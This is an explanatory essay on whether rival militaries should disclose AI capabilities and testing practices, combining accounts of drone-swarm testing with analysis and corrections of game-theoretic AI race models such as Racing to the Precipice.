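# Transparency about rival capabilities and testing practices in military AI races

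## What rival militaries can know about each other's AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to pick out targets in video, plan operations and, increasingly, steer uncrewed drones and vehicles. States that might fight each other watch what their rivals are building and try not to fall behind. This is a race at least in the sense that being ahead is valuable and being careful takes time. A state in such a race can know much or little about how capable a rival's systems are and, separately, about how carefully the rival tests them before soldiers get them.

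A well-known model suggests that states may be less safe if they know more about each other's AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled teams racing to build a powerful AI and found the risk of disaster lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Diplomats, however, ask for openness. At a February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed up to 20 principles, which included sharing information on national oversight "where consistent with national security", according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. A group of American, Chinese, Indian and European experts had already gone further by recommending that states publish aspects of how they test military AI. Their recommendations are summarised in *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model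 Practices* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the 2013 result is about knowledge of capability, while the diplomats are mostly asking about oversight and testing. Armstrong and colleagues also conceded in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

### Four things a rival might learn

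A state can know one of four things about a rival's military AI and nothing about the other three. One example is a swarm of autonomous drones that search an area together and attack what they find. The rival's *capability* is how far it could get in the race before it gives up any speed for safety. For a swarm, this includes how many drones can cooperate, over what distance and against which targets. The *rate of progress* is how fast those figures are improving. *Assurance practices* are the tests, reviews, standards and release rules the rival uses to decide that the swarm is safe and reliable enough to field. *Test results* are what particular tests showed about this particular swarm.

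When a military displays a drone swarm at a parade, foreign attachés can count the drones, measure the airframes from photographs and estimate speed and payload. This tells them something about capability, but not how much of the flying the software did, because drones can also hold formation on routes written beforehand, as they do at light shows. Live demonstrations leave a similar doubt. The US Army showed coordinated drone strikes at a live-fire event in Germany, as Singsit reported in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (2026). Two months earlier, Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, described a Swedish drone that chose its own target but relied on a map drawn by a human, which somebody watching the strike would not have seen.

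Monthly satellite photographs of a rival's factories and test ranges give a better view of how fast its hardware is progressing, because they show new halls, more launch containers and more craters. Craters show that something was tested, but not whether it passed. The photographs don't show progress in software. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competing AI firms, assumes that a firm's internal capabilities become observable only after a deployment lag. An army can probably make this lag longer than a firm can, since it doesn't need to release anything to earn revenue.

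The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is a published policy on how the US military tests AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic conditions. A rival who reads it learns a good deal about the assurance practices the US prescribes, but nothing about how any particular swarm performed. The rival also learns that the manual excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so it would not cover a swarm that learned its tactics through reinforcement learning.

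Failure reports are the most revealing disclosures. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built a dogfighting program that beat a human pilot in simulation. In a real aircraft, the safety pilots kept switching it off, often because of the same novel manoeuvres that had excited its developers, as the analyst Josh Wallin recounted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. From this account an outsider learns a test result, a limit on the program's capability, and something about assurance practices, since the pilots aboard had the authority to stop the test. Reports of success tend to reveal less. When the Pentagon named the winners of its second "Gauntlet" drone contest, ahead of a planned purchase of about 60,000 drones, the list gave a ranking, which doesn't by itself show in what conditions the winners fail (Harper, *Pentagon unveils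 top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, 2026).

### What testing involves, and why outsiders see so little of it

The US Air Force has traditionally divided testing into two kinds, as the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains. In developmental testing, engineers check that the system meets its specification and is safe to fly. In operational testing, ordinary crews use it in conditions as close to combat as possible to find out whether it does the job. The two are harder to separate with AI because the software keeps changing.

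A swarm is hard to test because of the many conditions it may meet, such as fog, low sun, power lines, refugees on a road, decoys, or friendly drones from another unit. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) puts the number of possible combinations at easily "billions to trillions". No test range can cover them all, so testers fly some, simulate many more, and infer the rest from that sample. This inference is fairly safe for an artillery shell, because physics connects one test to the next, and a slightly colder day only slightly changes how far the shell travels. It is less safe for a neural network, because there may be no physical model that predicts its output, and a small change in light could change what it classifies as a tank.

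This testing establishes the swarm's operating limits, which testers call the performance envelope. These are the conditions in which the evidence supports trusting the swarm. To find them, testers need data that the developers have never seen. Under the Department of Defense manual, they hold back an independent dataset that shares no examples with the training data and includes unfamiliar cases. Skipping this step makes the system look better than it is. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, warns that a model can be nearly perfect in a sterile test and then fail on a civilian truck that someone has disguised as a military one. He works for Scale AI, which has an interest in selling evaluation, but the dogfighting program went wrong in much the same way.

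Military AI systems need to be tested again when they are updated. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, quoted in the Department of Defense guidebook, requires new checks after changes to make sure that critical safety features still work, and some changes may require retesting the whole system. The National Academies committee wanted at least a short operational test before any substantive update to a lethal or safety-critical system reaches the field. Performance can also decline without an update, as real conditions diverge from the training data. Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, expects updates "in hours and days, not months and years", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. At that pace, a successful test may reveal very little about how the system will perform a month later.

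A rival can measure a drone's speed by radar in seconds and estimate its maximum range from the size of its battery and airframe, whatever the owner claims. Careful testing leaves no such physical evidence on the drone. Two swarms can look the same and fly the same display even if only one developer tested its swarm in a thousand simulated runs in fog.

A flawless public display is weak evidence that a swarm was well tested. Suppose, for illustration, that a well-tested swarm fails on 1 flight in 100 and a badly tested one on 1 in 20. The well-tested swarm would complete ten public flights without a fault about 90% of the time, and the badly tested one about 60% of the time. An observer who started at even odds would, after ten perfect flights, be only about 60% confident that the swarm was well tested. That confidence should be lower still if the organisers chose days with good weather,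 as seems likely.

Compliance with safety rules is also weak evidence of how thoroughly a military has tested its AI. The guidebook describes a team that ran an extra hazard analysis on an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory safety processes and before the flight tests. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. A programme that stopped at the mandatory steps would have looked just as compliant from abroad. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) warns that even a system's own users or testers may not know about some of its AI components, which it calls "hidden AI".

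Outsiders can tell from a state's test ranges, budgets, manuals and crashes whether it has the means to test military AI well. It is much harder for them to establish whether the state used those means on a particular swarm before a given deployment.

### The trade between safety and speed

Testing takes months, and a rival may make progress in that time. Anduril, an American maker of military drones, said that flying its new drone wingman semi-autonomously from the start would let it "leapfrog" parts of the testing process, as Losey reported in *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* (2025). This may be an efficient way to test, but a foreign reader can't tell from the statement whether Anduril is being efficient or cutting corners.

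Shanahan worried that systems rushed out to beat China would fail on the battlefield, which would make the time gained worth little. Wallin worries that the Pentagon will get bogged down in process by testing office tools as if they were weapons. Race models reduce these concerns to a single *safety level*, which ranges from no care to full care and is also the probability that the system works without disaster. In these models, lowering safety improves a competitor's position in the race.

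In this example, two states, A and B, are each about to field a swarm, and each can test fully or cut testing short. The payoffs below follow from figures in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study of a two-player race game. They are State A's points, where higher is better. State B's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

| Chance that cutting ends in disaster | Both test | A cuts, B tests | A tests, B cuts | Both cut |
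|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 59 | 85.1 | 5.4 | 47.6 |
| 70% | 59 | 36.5 | 5.4 | 20.4 |
| 95% | 59 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

In the 30% row, if B tests, A gets 59 by testing and 85.1 by cutting. If B cuts, A gets 5.4 by testing and 47.6 by cutting. Either way, cutting is A's *best response*, the choice that gets it the most given what the other side does. The same is true for B, so both cut and each gets 47.6, when both could have had 59 by testing. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices where neither state gains by changing its own choice alone. The term means only that the outcome is stable, and a stable outcome can still be bad for everyone.

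This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people often describe military AI that way. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, did so at the A Coruña summit, according to mts.kg's *World Powers Failed to Agree on Control Over Military AI*. In the 70% row, however, A does best by testing if B tests (59 against 36.5) and by cutting if B cuts (20.4 against 5.4). There are now two equilibria, one where both test and one where both cut. With these payoffs, A should test if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that B is testing too. In the 95% row, A does best by testing whatever B does.

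In a single round of this game, news about B's testing can change A's decision only in the middle case, where the risk of disaster is between about 52% and about 92%. Both percentages depend on the very large prize that this game gives to whoever gets ahead, and would be lower with a smaller prize, so they are not estimates for real drones. A disaster in this game harms only the player who cut corners, whereas in the 2013 model it leaves everybody with nothing. A swarm that attacks the wrong troops on a tense border probably falls between the two.

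### From firms to states

Much of this theory was developed for companies and research teams, and some of it assumes a market. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams share the income from AI products in proportion to their speed, and a team caught cutting safety earns nothing because nobody uses its product. If word gets out that a state tested its drone swarm badly, the state may lose export orders or the trust of allies, but it can still use the swarm because its army doesn't depend on customers. The remedy in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a pledge by firms to give away part of any enormous profits, also has no obvious military equivalent.

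Best-response reasoning also applies to military races, since it requires only two sides that care about the result and react to each other, but losing can do more harm. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can each race or pause. The loser's payoff shrinks as the winner's advantage grows, and for states that advantage may include the power to coerce. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) goes further by defining a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure even if its own arsenal is unchanged. The paper concludes that states will reduce safety to the minimum, but this follows partly from the formula's omission of what a state loses in its own accidents.

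The assumption that the race has a finish line applies least well to military AI. A race to build the first powerful AI might end when one side wins. Drone swarms are developed in successive generations, so a state that cuts testing this year has to deal with its rivals' reaction next year.

Firms build the drones, and market pressure still applies to them because the defence ministry can refuse to buy. CNAS recommends that the Pentagon use its contracts to require firms to disclose how a system was engineered and which parts of it use AI, but a foreign rival has no contract through which to require the same disclosure.

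## A model in which more information about capabilities raises risk

A simple model in which two states choose either full or reduced testing treats them as equally capable. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report which Armstrong and colleagues published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016, lets capability differ and lets safety take any value from none to full. Its best-known result is an *information hazard*, which Bostrom (2011) defines in *Information Hazards* as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help somebody to cause it. A blueprint for a nuclear weapon is an obvious example because it teaches the reader how to build one. In the race model, teams learn only how far ahead or behind they are, but that is enough to change how careful they are.

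### The rules of the race

Each of n teams has a capability x, drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest score, x − s, wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster. So if the winner has safety s, its expected payoff is s, and each loser's is (1 − e)s.

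Full safety lowers a state's score by exactly one point, so μ, the weight of capability, can be expressed as testing time. Suppose fully testing a drone swarm takes six months. Then μ = 2 means that the strongest state the model allows would finish a year before the weakest if both took the same care, and μ = 0.5 means three months before. When μ is high, cutting safety rarely changes who wins.

Everybody knows n, μ and e. What varies is whether teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's.

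### Solving the three cases

**No information.** Teams that don't know even their own capability have nothing to tell them apart, so in equilibrium they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is better than losing to an equally careful rival by s − (1 − e)s, which is es, so the team gains esε/μ. It also pays a price, because its system is now less safe in the races it would have won anyway, and that costs it ε/n. The two balance when

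s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, teams choose full safety and there is no risk at all. Otherwise the risk is 1 − μ/(en).

**Private information.** Now a team can match its safety to its own capability. With two teams, suppose that safety is some fixed fraction k of capability, so that s = kx and the score is (1 − k)x. The stronger team then always wins, and a team with capability x expects to win with probability x/μ. If it lowers its safety by ε, it overtakes rivals who are up to ε/(1 − k) more capable, and its chance of winning rises by ε/((1 − k)μ). Each extra win is again worth es, or ekx. The price is ε times the x/μ chance that it would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the price gives ek/(1 − k) = 1, so k = 1/(1 + e) and

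s = x/(1 + e),

up to full safety at x = 1 + e. With n teams the divisor is e(n − 1) + 1. Strong teams are careful and weak ones gamble.

**Public information.** Call the strongest team's lead over the second Δ. If the leader picks safety s, the second team can overtake it only by going just below s − Δ, and would then expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the most safety the leader can afford is

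s = Δ/e,

or full safety if its lead is at least e. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also give the second team's safety level, which is (1 − e)Δ/e when the race is close. This puts its score exactly level with the leader's. If the leader took any more care, it would lose.

The risk of disaster in each case is the average of 1 − s over all possible winners. The results for two teams are as follows.

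| What teams know | Risk when μ is small | Risk when μ is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − μ/(2e), for μ below 2e | 0 |
| Only their own | 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)), for μ below 1 + e | (1 + e)²/(3μ²) |
| Everybody's | 1 − μ/(3e), for μ below e | e/μ − e²/(3μ²) |

### Two races with opposite answers

For two bitter rivals (e = 1) in a race where capability matters a good deal (μ = 2), the risk of disaster is 0 with no information, 1/3 with private information and 5/12 with public information. The paper became well known for this pattern of risk rising with information.

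Halving the enmity and cutting the weight of capability to a quarter gives e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5. The risk is then 1/2 with no information, 7/9 with private information and 2/3 with public information. All three are higher than before, because a small cut in safety can more easily change who wins, but public information is safer than private.

Particular pairs of teams show where the difference comes from. These are from the first race, with e = 1 and μ = 2.

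| Capabilities of A and B | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.7 | 10% | 90% |
| 1.8 and 0.3 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 80% | 90% |

In the top row, A is strong, expects to be ahead, and tests carefully. Its rival, B, is right behind it, but neither knows this. Once both find out, A has to give up nearly all its safety to stay in front. In the middle row, making capabilities public helps, because A learns that it can test fully without losing its lead and B learns that chasing A would be pointless. In the bottom row, A is weak and takes risks regardless of what it knows.

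Private information is therefore dangerous mainly when the winner is weak, which requires every team to be weak. Public information is dangerous when the top two teams are close in capability, whether they are strong or weak. With two teams, the chance that both fall below a fixed capability shrinks as 1/μ² as μ grows, while the chance that they are within a fixed distance of each other shrinks only as 1/μ. At e = 1 and μ = 10, the risk is 1.3% with private information and 9.7% with public information.

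In the second race, where μ = 0.5, even a team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of only a third under private information, because it can't rule out a rival that is nearly as strong. Under public information, a leader that is 0.25 ahead can choose a safety level of a half, because the second team, with an enmity of 0.5, is fairly willing to lose to a careful winner.

Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret the space race as a case in which publicity about a rival's capabilities was dangerous. President Eisenhower gave speed low priority in the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. An American launch failed that December, and another succeeded the next month, only four months after Sputnik. The timing fits the model, but this is one case, and existing problems in the programme may have contributed as much to the failed launch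 as haste did.

### When public information is the riskier

The closed forms show exactly where the ranking changes. If μ is at least e + 1, public information is worse than private when

e/μ − e²/(3μ²) > (e + 1)²/(3μ²).

Multiplying through by 3μ² and rearranging gives

μ > ((e + 1)² + e²)/(3e).

Emery-Xu and colleagues print this condition with (e + 1) cubed, which must be a mistake. With e = 1, their version would make public information safer up to μ = 3, but at μ = 2 the risk is 5/12 with public information and 1/3 without it.

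The condition gives the crossover only for enmities up to about 0.62. Above that, its right-hand side is smaller than e + 1, so public information is worse throughout the range where the condition applies, and the crossover lies at a lower μ. Comparing the other formulas in the same way gives the results for the remaining cases.

| Enmity e | Public information is riskier when μ is above |
|---|---|
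| 0.1 | 4.07 |
| 0.25 | 2.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

At e = 1 the two are equally risky below the crossover. At every lower enmity, public information is strictly safer below it.

With two teams, making capabilities public raises the risk by at most 15 percentage points, from 12% to 27% at e = 1 and μ = 3.3. It can lower the risk by far more, for example from 68% to 10% at e = 0.05 and μ = 0.5.

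The 68% arises even though the two teams hardly mind which of them wins, because they still mind whether the winner is careful. Under private information, weaker teams are less careful, and at low enmity all the scores are close together. A team that took slightly more care would fall behind much weaker and more reckless rivals, so each stays careless to keep such a rival from winning. When capabilities are public, a lead of only 0.05 is enough for the stronger team to test fully.

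Deciding which of these races resembles a military one takes some judgement. Enmity in the model measures how bad it would be to lose this particular race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low for a next-generation fighter jet or tank, even between bitter rivals, because coming second is only marginally worse than coming first. Enmity is probably also low for drone swarms that arrive in successive generations. It would be close to e = 1 for a system that gave its first owner lasting power to coerce everybody else.

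Extra teams make public information worse. When μ is large enough for some teams to test fully, the general formulas are

private risk = (e(n − 1) + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ)

public risk = 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

At e = 1 and μ = 10, going from two teams to five raises the public risk from 9.7% to 22%, because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability. The private risk falls from 1.3% to 0.5%, because the best of five teams is rarely weak. The private risk falls only when μ is high. At μ = 2, the same increase in teams doubles it from 1/3 to 2/3.

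### What holds throughout

Armstrong and colleagues observe in the body of their paper that public information about capabilities can be safer than private information when μ and e are low. People often summarise the paper as showing that more information is always worse, which is understandable because the abstract and conclusion both state that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, which builds on the model, states more accurately that knowing more about one's position *can* raise the risk.

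No information is the safest case for every μ and e. Teams are also better off without information. In the race with e = 1 and μ = 2, each team's expected payoff before the draw is 0.5 with no information, 0.33 with private information and 0.29 with public information.

This is hard to turn into advice. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to the no-information case, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which route would work. An army with a working swarm knows roughly how good it is, and if it didn't, it would have a strong reason to find out. Suppose that in the same race both teams are ignorant and test fully, and one of them secretly learns that its capability is only 0.2. If it keeps testing fully, it wins 10% of the time and expects a payoff of 0.10. If it cuts its safety to 0.6, it wins 30% of the time and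 expects 0.18. Both teams benefit from shared ignorance, but each would like to be the one that secretly learns its own capability. The realistic comparison for states is therefore between private and public information, where more information can either raise or lower risk.

### How much rests on the assumptions

In the model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a "strong assumption". They find that when luck also affects who wins, public information is riskier than private information only if a small lead still nearly guarantees a win.

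Each team also chooses its level of safety only once, at the same time as the others, so no team can see a rival cut testing and respond, or hold back this year in the hope that the rival will do the same next year. Armstrong and colleagues say in a footnote that one could model a dynamic process instead. Secrecy can have the opposite effect in a race that continues over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms' capabilities stay hidden until deployment.

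In the model, only the winner's system can do harm, because the loser's is never switched on. This makes the public case look safer than it should, since the second team is always the less careful of the two and, at e = 1, drops its precautions altogether when the race is close. In practice, a state that comes second with its drone swarm will probably field it anyway. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count for up to half of the total, the danger rose in all three information cases. Losers are usually the weaker and more reckless side, and each state takes less care because it gets less of the benefit.

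The shared disaster does not have to end the world. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* gives the example of a disaster that leads to a complete ban on the technology, which would hurt careful and careless competitors equally. If the damage falls mainly on the state that cut corners, that state has more reason to test than it does in the model.

In the model, safety only slows a team down. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *AI arms race* suggested that developers would need to be safe in some respects for their systems to be effective in the real world. This is plausible for weapons. A swarm that loses track of its targets in fog is both dangerous and ineffective, so testing that finds the fault improves the team's score as well as its safety. The team faces a trade-off between speed and safety only after it has done that kind of testing.

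In all three cases, the model assumes that teams correctly predict how much safety a rival of a given capability will choose, so they never observe its testing and don't need to. This is the assumption that matters most for openness about testing. Suppose that e = 0.5 and the leader is 0.25 ahead. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, knowing that its rival will choose 0.25. If the leader wrongly believed that the rival was doing no testing, it would cut its own safety to 0.25 to be sure of winning, and the risk of disaster would rise from 50% to 75%. Since neither team's capability has changed, the whole increase comes from the leader's mistake about its rival's safety level, which the model's assumption rules out.

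Finally, information in the model comes from outside, so nobody decides what to reveal. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a laboratory that does decide. The laboratory has found verifiable evidence that its system is dangerous, and a public warning would let others prepare. But this safety information is also an information hazard. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may take the warning as a sign that the laboratory is ahead and speed up.

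The hint is weaker than it looks, because laboratories that are ahead have more to lose from a chase and more often keep quiet. Suppose 60% of the laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and the rival finds it worthwhile to speed up only if the chance that the sender is advanced is at least 50%. Let a chase reduce an advanced laboratory's payoff by 2 and a less advanced one's by 1, and let a warning be worth 1 to the sender, before costs. By Ding's formulas, the rival then speeds up after a quarter of warnings. At that rate, enough advanced laboratories stay silent that only 50% of those that warn are advanced, which leaves the rival indifferent between speeding up and not. If a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would also hurt it, voluntary warnings reduce the overall accident risk despite the chase. Outside rewards for warning can undo this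 reduction. The laboratories in the model could be military developers, though a state may have fewer outside defenders it wants to warn.

### The jump at the point of winning

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post from 2018, traces the race to the bottom to a mathematical feature of models like this one, which it describes as a cliff in the payoffs. Two teams that know they are exactly level, both with a safety level of 0.8 and an enmity of 0.5, each win half the time and expect a payoff of 0.6. If one of them lowers its safety to 0.799, it wins every time and expects 0.799. An arbitrarily small cut in safety brings a gain of fixed size, so it is always worth making. The rival has the same incentive, and the undercutting stops only when safety reaches zero.

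The post then replaces the cliff with a slope, so that a bit more speed gives a bit more chance of winning. A team should now move effort from safety to speed only if

(relative fall in its chance of being safe) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (relative loss if the rival wins).

For the two evenly matched teams, the right-hand side is 0.5. Lowering safety by 1%, from 0.80 to 0.792, is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of winning by more than 2%, from 50% to above 51%. It does so in only some races, so a race to the bottom is no longer automatic.

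A commenter under *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* argued that it is probably not a problem for competitors to know somewhat more about each other. Real races mostly lack the cliff, the commenter wrote, because nobody is sure who will win and because whoever comes second can still capture a lot of value. Uncertainty about the winner applies to both companies and states, but the argument about second place works better for companies that share a market, since a state may lose security in proportion to what its rival gains.

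This seems to be the best explanation of the 2013 result, including both the part that always holds and the part that doesn't. When a team doesn't know anybody's capability, a small cut in safety raises its chance of winning by only ε/μ. Its ignorance makes the odds change gradually, as luck would. With full information, a small cut can decide who wins. But the objection doesn't remove the effect entirely. Even when the odds change gradually, a small gain in speed changes them most when two teams are level, so learning that a rival is close should still make a state somewhat less careful.

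Under this rule, knowledge of a rival's testing matters because the loss if the rival wins depends on how careful the rival is compared with oneself. At an enmity of 0.5, the relative loss is 0.5 if the rival is equally careful and 0.75 if it is half as careful. If the rival is twice as careful, the loss is zero, and no gain in speed justifies cutting safety, because a safe win by the rival is worth as much as a risky win of one's own. So the better a rival's testing appears to be, the weaker the case for cutting safety.

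### Secrecy and enmity

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that outsiders might encourage teams to share information when μ and e are low, and to keep it secret when they are higher. In a footnote to the second half of this advice, they add that secrecy gets in the way of trust because it makes agreements harder to reach. This point matters more than its place in a footnote suggests, because secrecy would work against both of the paper's other proposals for reducing risk, which are to lower enmity by building trust and sharing technology, and to negotiate a way out of the equilibrium.

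Publishing capabilities could lower the risk if openness also reduced the hostility between the two sides enough. At μ = 2 and an enmity of e = 1, the risk is 33% if capabilities stay private and 42% if they are published. If openness reduced enmity to 0.5, the public risk would be 23%. The public risk would fall to 33% at an enmity of about 0.76, so openness would have to remove roughly a quarter of the hostility to avoid raising the risk. The model can't show whether it would, because e is fixed before the race begins and nothing a team reveals can change it.

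## How luck in the race changes the result

In the 2013 model, the state with the higher score always wins, even if its lead is a single day of testing. Real development is less predictable. In a forum summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager recount that Enrico Fermi was the first to use graphite to slow neutrons in a reactor, although Soviet scientists had made the same discovery earlier and failed to apply it. Their journal paper adapts the 2013 model to two states racing for a military technology and adds luck as a factor in who wins.

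### A win that is only probable

Capabilities, safety levels and payoffs stay as they were, and a state's score is still its capability minus its safety, x − s. The score now sets only the odds. If A's score is k_A and B's is k_B, then

chance that A wins = exp(m·k_A) / (exp(m·k_A) + exp(m·k_B)).

The chance of winning is a logistic curve that depends only on the difference between the scores, and m, the decisiveness of the race, sets its steepness. At m = 0, both sides are equally likely to win. As m grows without limit, a win for the side with the higher score approaches certainty, as in the 2013 model.

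Suppose again that fully testing a drone swarm takes six months and costs one point.

| Decisiveness m | Chance of winning with an 18-day lead | Chance with a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 62% |
| 3 | 57% | 82% |
| 6 | 65% | 95% |
| 20 | 88% | over 99.9% |
| No luck | 100% | 100% |

Luck removes the cliff in the payoffs that drove evenly matched states to zero safety. Take two states that know they are exactly level and both choose safety s. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning is better than losing by es, so it gains esmε/4. The price is ε times the one-half chance that it would have won anyway. These balance when

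s = 2/(em),

up to full safety. The same result follows from the equilibrium conditions that Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, derived in an earlier draft. At e = 0.9 and m = 6, two level states each choose a safety level of 0.37. If m is about 2.2 or less they both test fully, even though they are bitter rivals and know that they are neck and neck.

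### Whose safety changes when capabilities become public

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two opposing effects of revealing capabilities. States may compete less if they learn that they are far apart, or cut safety to get ahead if they learn that they are close. The table below applies the paper's equilibrium conditions to an enmity of 0.9.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Safety of leader and laggard at m = 6 | Chance that the laggard wins | Risk at m = 6 | Safety of leader and laggard without luck | Risk without luck |
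|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 50% | 63% | 0 and 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.41 and 0.34 | 45% | 62% | 0.11 and 0.01 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.63 and 0.29 | 28% | 46% | 0.56 and 0.06 | 44% |
| 1.0 | 1 and 0.30 | 15% | 10% | 1 and 0.10 | 0% |

"Compete less" describes the leader. Without luck, the leader's safety rises with the gap until the leader tests fully, while the laggard's safety stays at (1 − e) times the leader's, or a tenth of it here. A wide gap is safe in that case because the laggard can't win, so it never switches on its poorly tested system.

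Luck weakens both effects. It makes close races much less dangerous, because a small cut in safety no longer guarantees a win. But it makes races with wide gaps slightly more dangerous, because the careless laggard now wins some of the time. At a gap of 1.0, the leader tests fully, but a 10% risk remains, all of it from the laggard's lucky wins.

### The switch at m = 6, and a problem with it

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared secrecy with openness by simulating races with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9 over a range of m. They found that public information was safer than private information below about m = 6 and riskier above it. At very low m, nobody cuts corners in either case. They conclude that disclosure helps in the early, uncertain stages of a technology.

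The proposed explanation is how quickly states react as luck starts to matter. Under public information, the worst races are the close ones, where a small cut in safety could decide the winner. Both states become more careful as soon as such a cut no longer does so. Under private information, the worst races are between weak states, which don't know how close their rival is and have less reason to change.

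In the fully decisive limit, the 2013 closed forms give a risk of about 49.5% in the example whether information is public or private, because at e = 0.9 the two risks cross almost exactly at μ = 1.44. The extra risk from public information above m = 6 must therefore shrink to nothing as m keeps rising. This is hard to see from the paper's printed condition for that limit, which contains a mistaken cube that puts the crossover at μ = 2.84.

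The private half of the comparison has a more serious problem. As μ shrinks to zero in the model, both states come to have the same capability, and everybody knows it. Private and public information are then the same thing, so states should choose the same safety under either. The paper's formulas for public information and for no information agree, giving 0.37 at m = 6 and e = 0.9, but its formula for private information gives 0.25. The proof in Emery and colleagues' draft suggests why. It adds the rival's luck to the rival's capability, then has the rival choose its safety to suit the total, as if it knew its luck in advance.

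If each state knows only its own capability when it chooses, the private case has to be solved numerically. Approximate solutions are as follows.

| Race | Private risk | Public risk |
|---|---|---|
| e = 0.9, μ = 1.44, m = 3 | 13% | 18% |
| e = 0.9, μ = 1.44, m = 6 | 35% | 44% |
| e = 0.9, μ = 1.44, no luck | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5, m = 6 | 27% | 28% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5, no luck | 78% | 67% |

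With luck added, private information is safer at both intermediate values of m in the bitter race, and there is no sign of the switch. This makes sense, since not knowing the rival's capability blurs the contest much as luck does. In the milder race, luck removes nearly all of the difference information makes.

The claim that openness about capability is safer in uncertain races lacks the support that the paper seems to give it. The finding that luck itself greatly lowers the risk does hold up. In the bitter race, going from no luck to m = 3 cuts the public risk by almost two thirds, while the choice between secrecy and openness moves it by five to nine points. Emery-Xu and colleagues caution against relying on any single model, including their own.

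### When the loser's system can also fail

The comparison so far counts only the winner's safety. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's count too, the chance of avoiding disaster becomes

γ × (winner's safety) + (1 − γ) × (loser's safety),

where γ runs from 1, when only the winner matters, down to 0.5, when both matter equally. A lower γ means more risk. With no information the size of the effect is easy to work out, because each state's safety gets multiplied by 1 − e(1 − γ). At μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, without luck, states choose a safety level of 0.8 when γ = 1 and 0.44 when γ = 0.5, so the risk goes from 20% to 56%.

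This makes openness less reassuring when one state is far ahead. A leader that learns it is a full point ahead tests fully, but its rival's safety is still only 0.1. If both systems count equally and neither state changes its behaviour, the risk is 45% instead of zero. Both sides are likely to field drone swarms whoever finishes first, so a γ near 0.5 seems more realistic for them than a γ of 1.

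### A laggard that can still win

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) is mainly about the laggard's carelessness. It models a race over many rounds. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which its rival can see, and some chance of moving up in each round. A state can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. Deploying the most powerful version it can build is risky, while a version one level below is safer because the state understands it better. At level 3 the technology works perfectly. The harm to a state is e if it loses and 1 if there is a disaster. Since e is always below 1, every state would rather lose than have a disaster.

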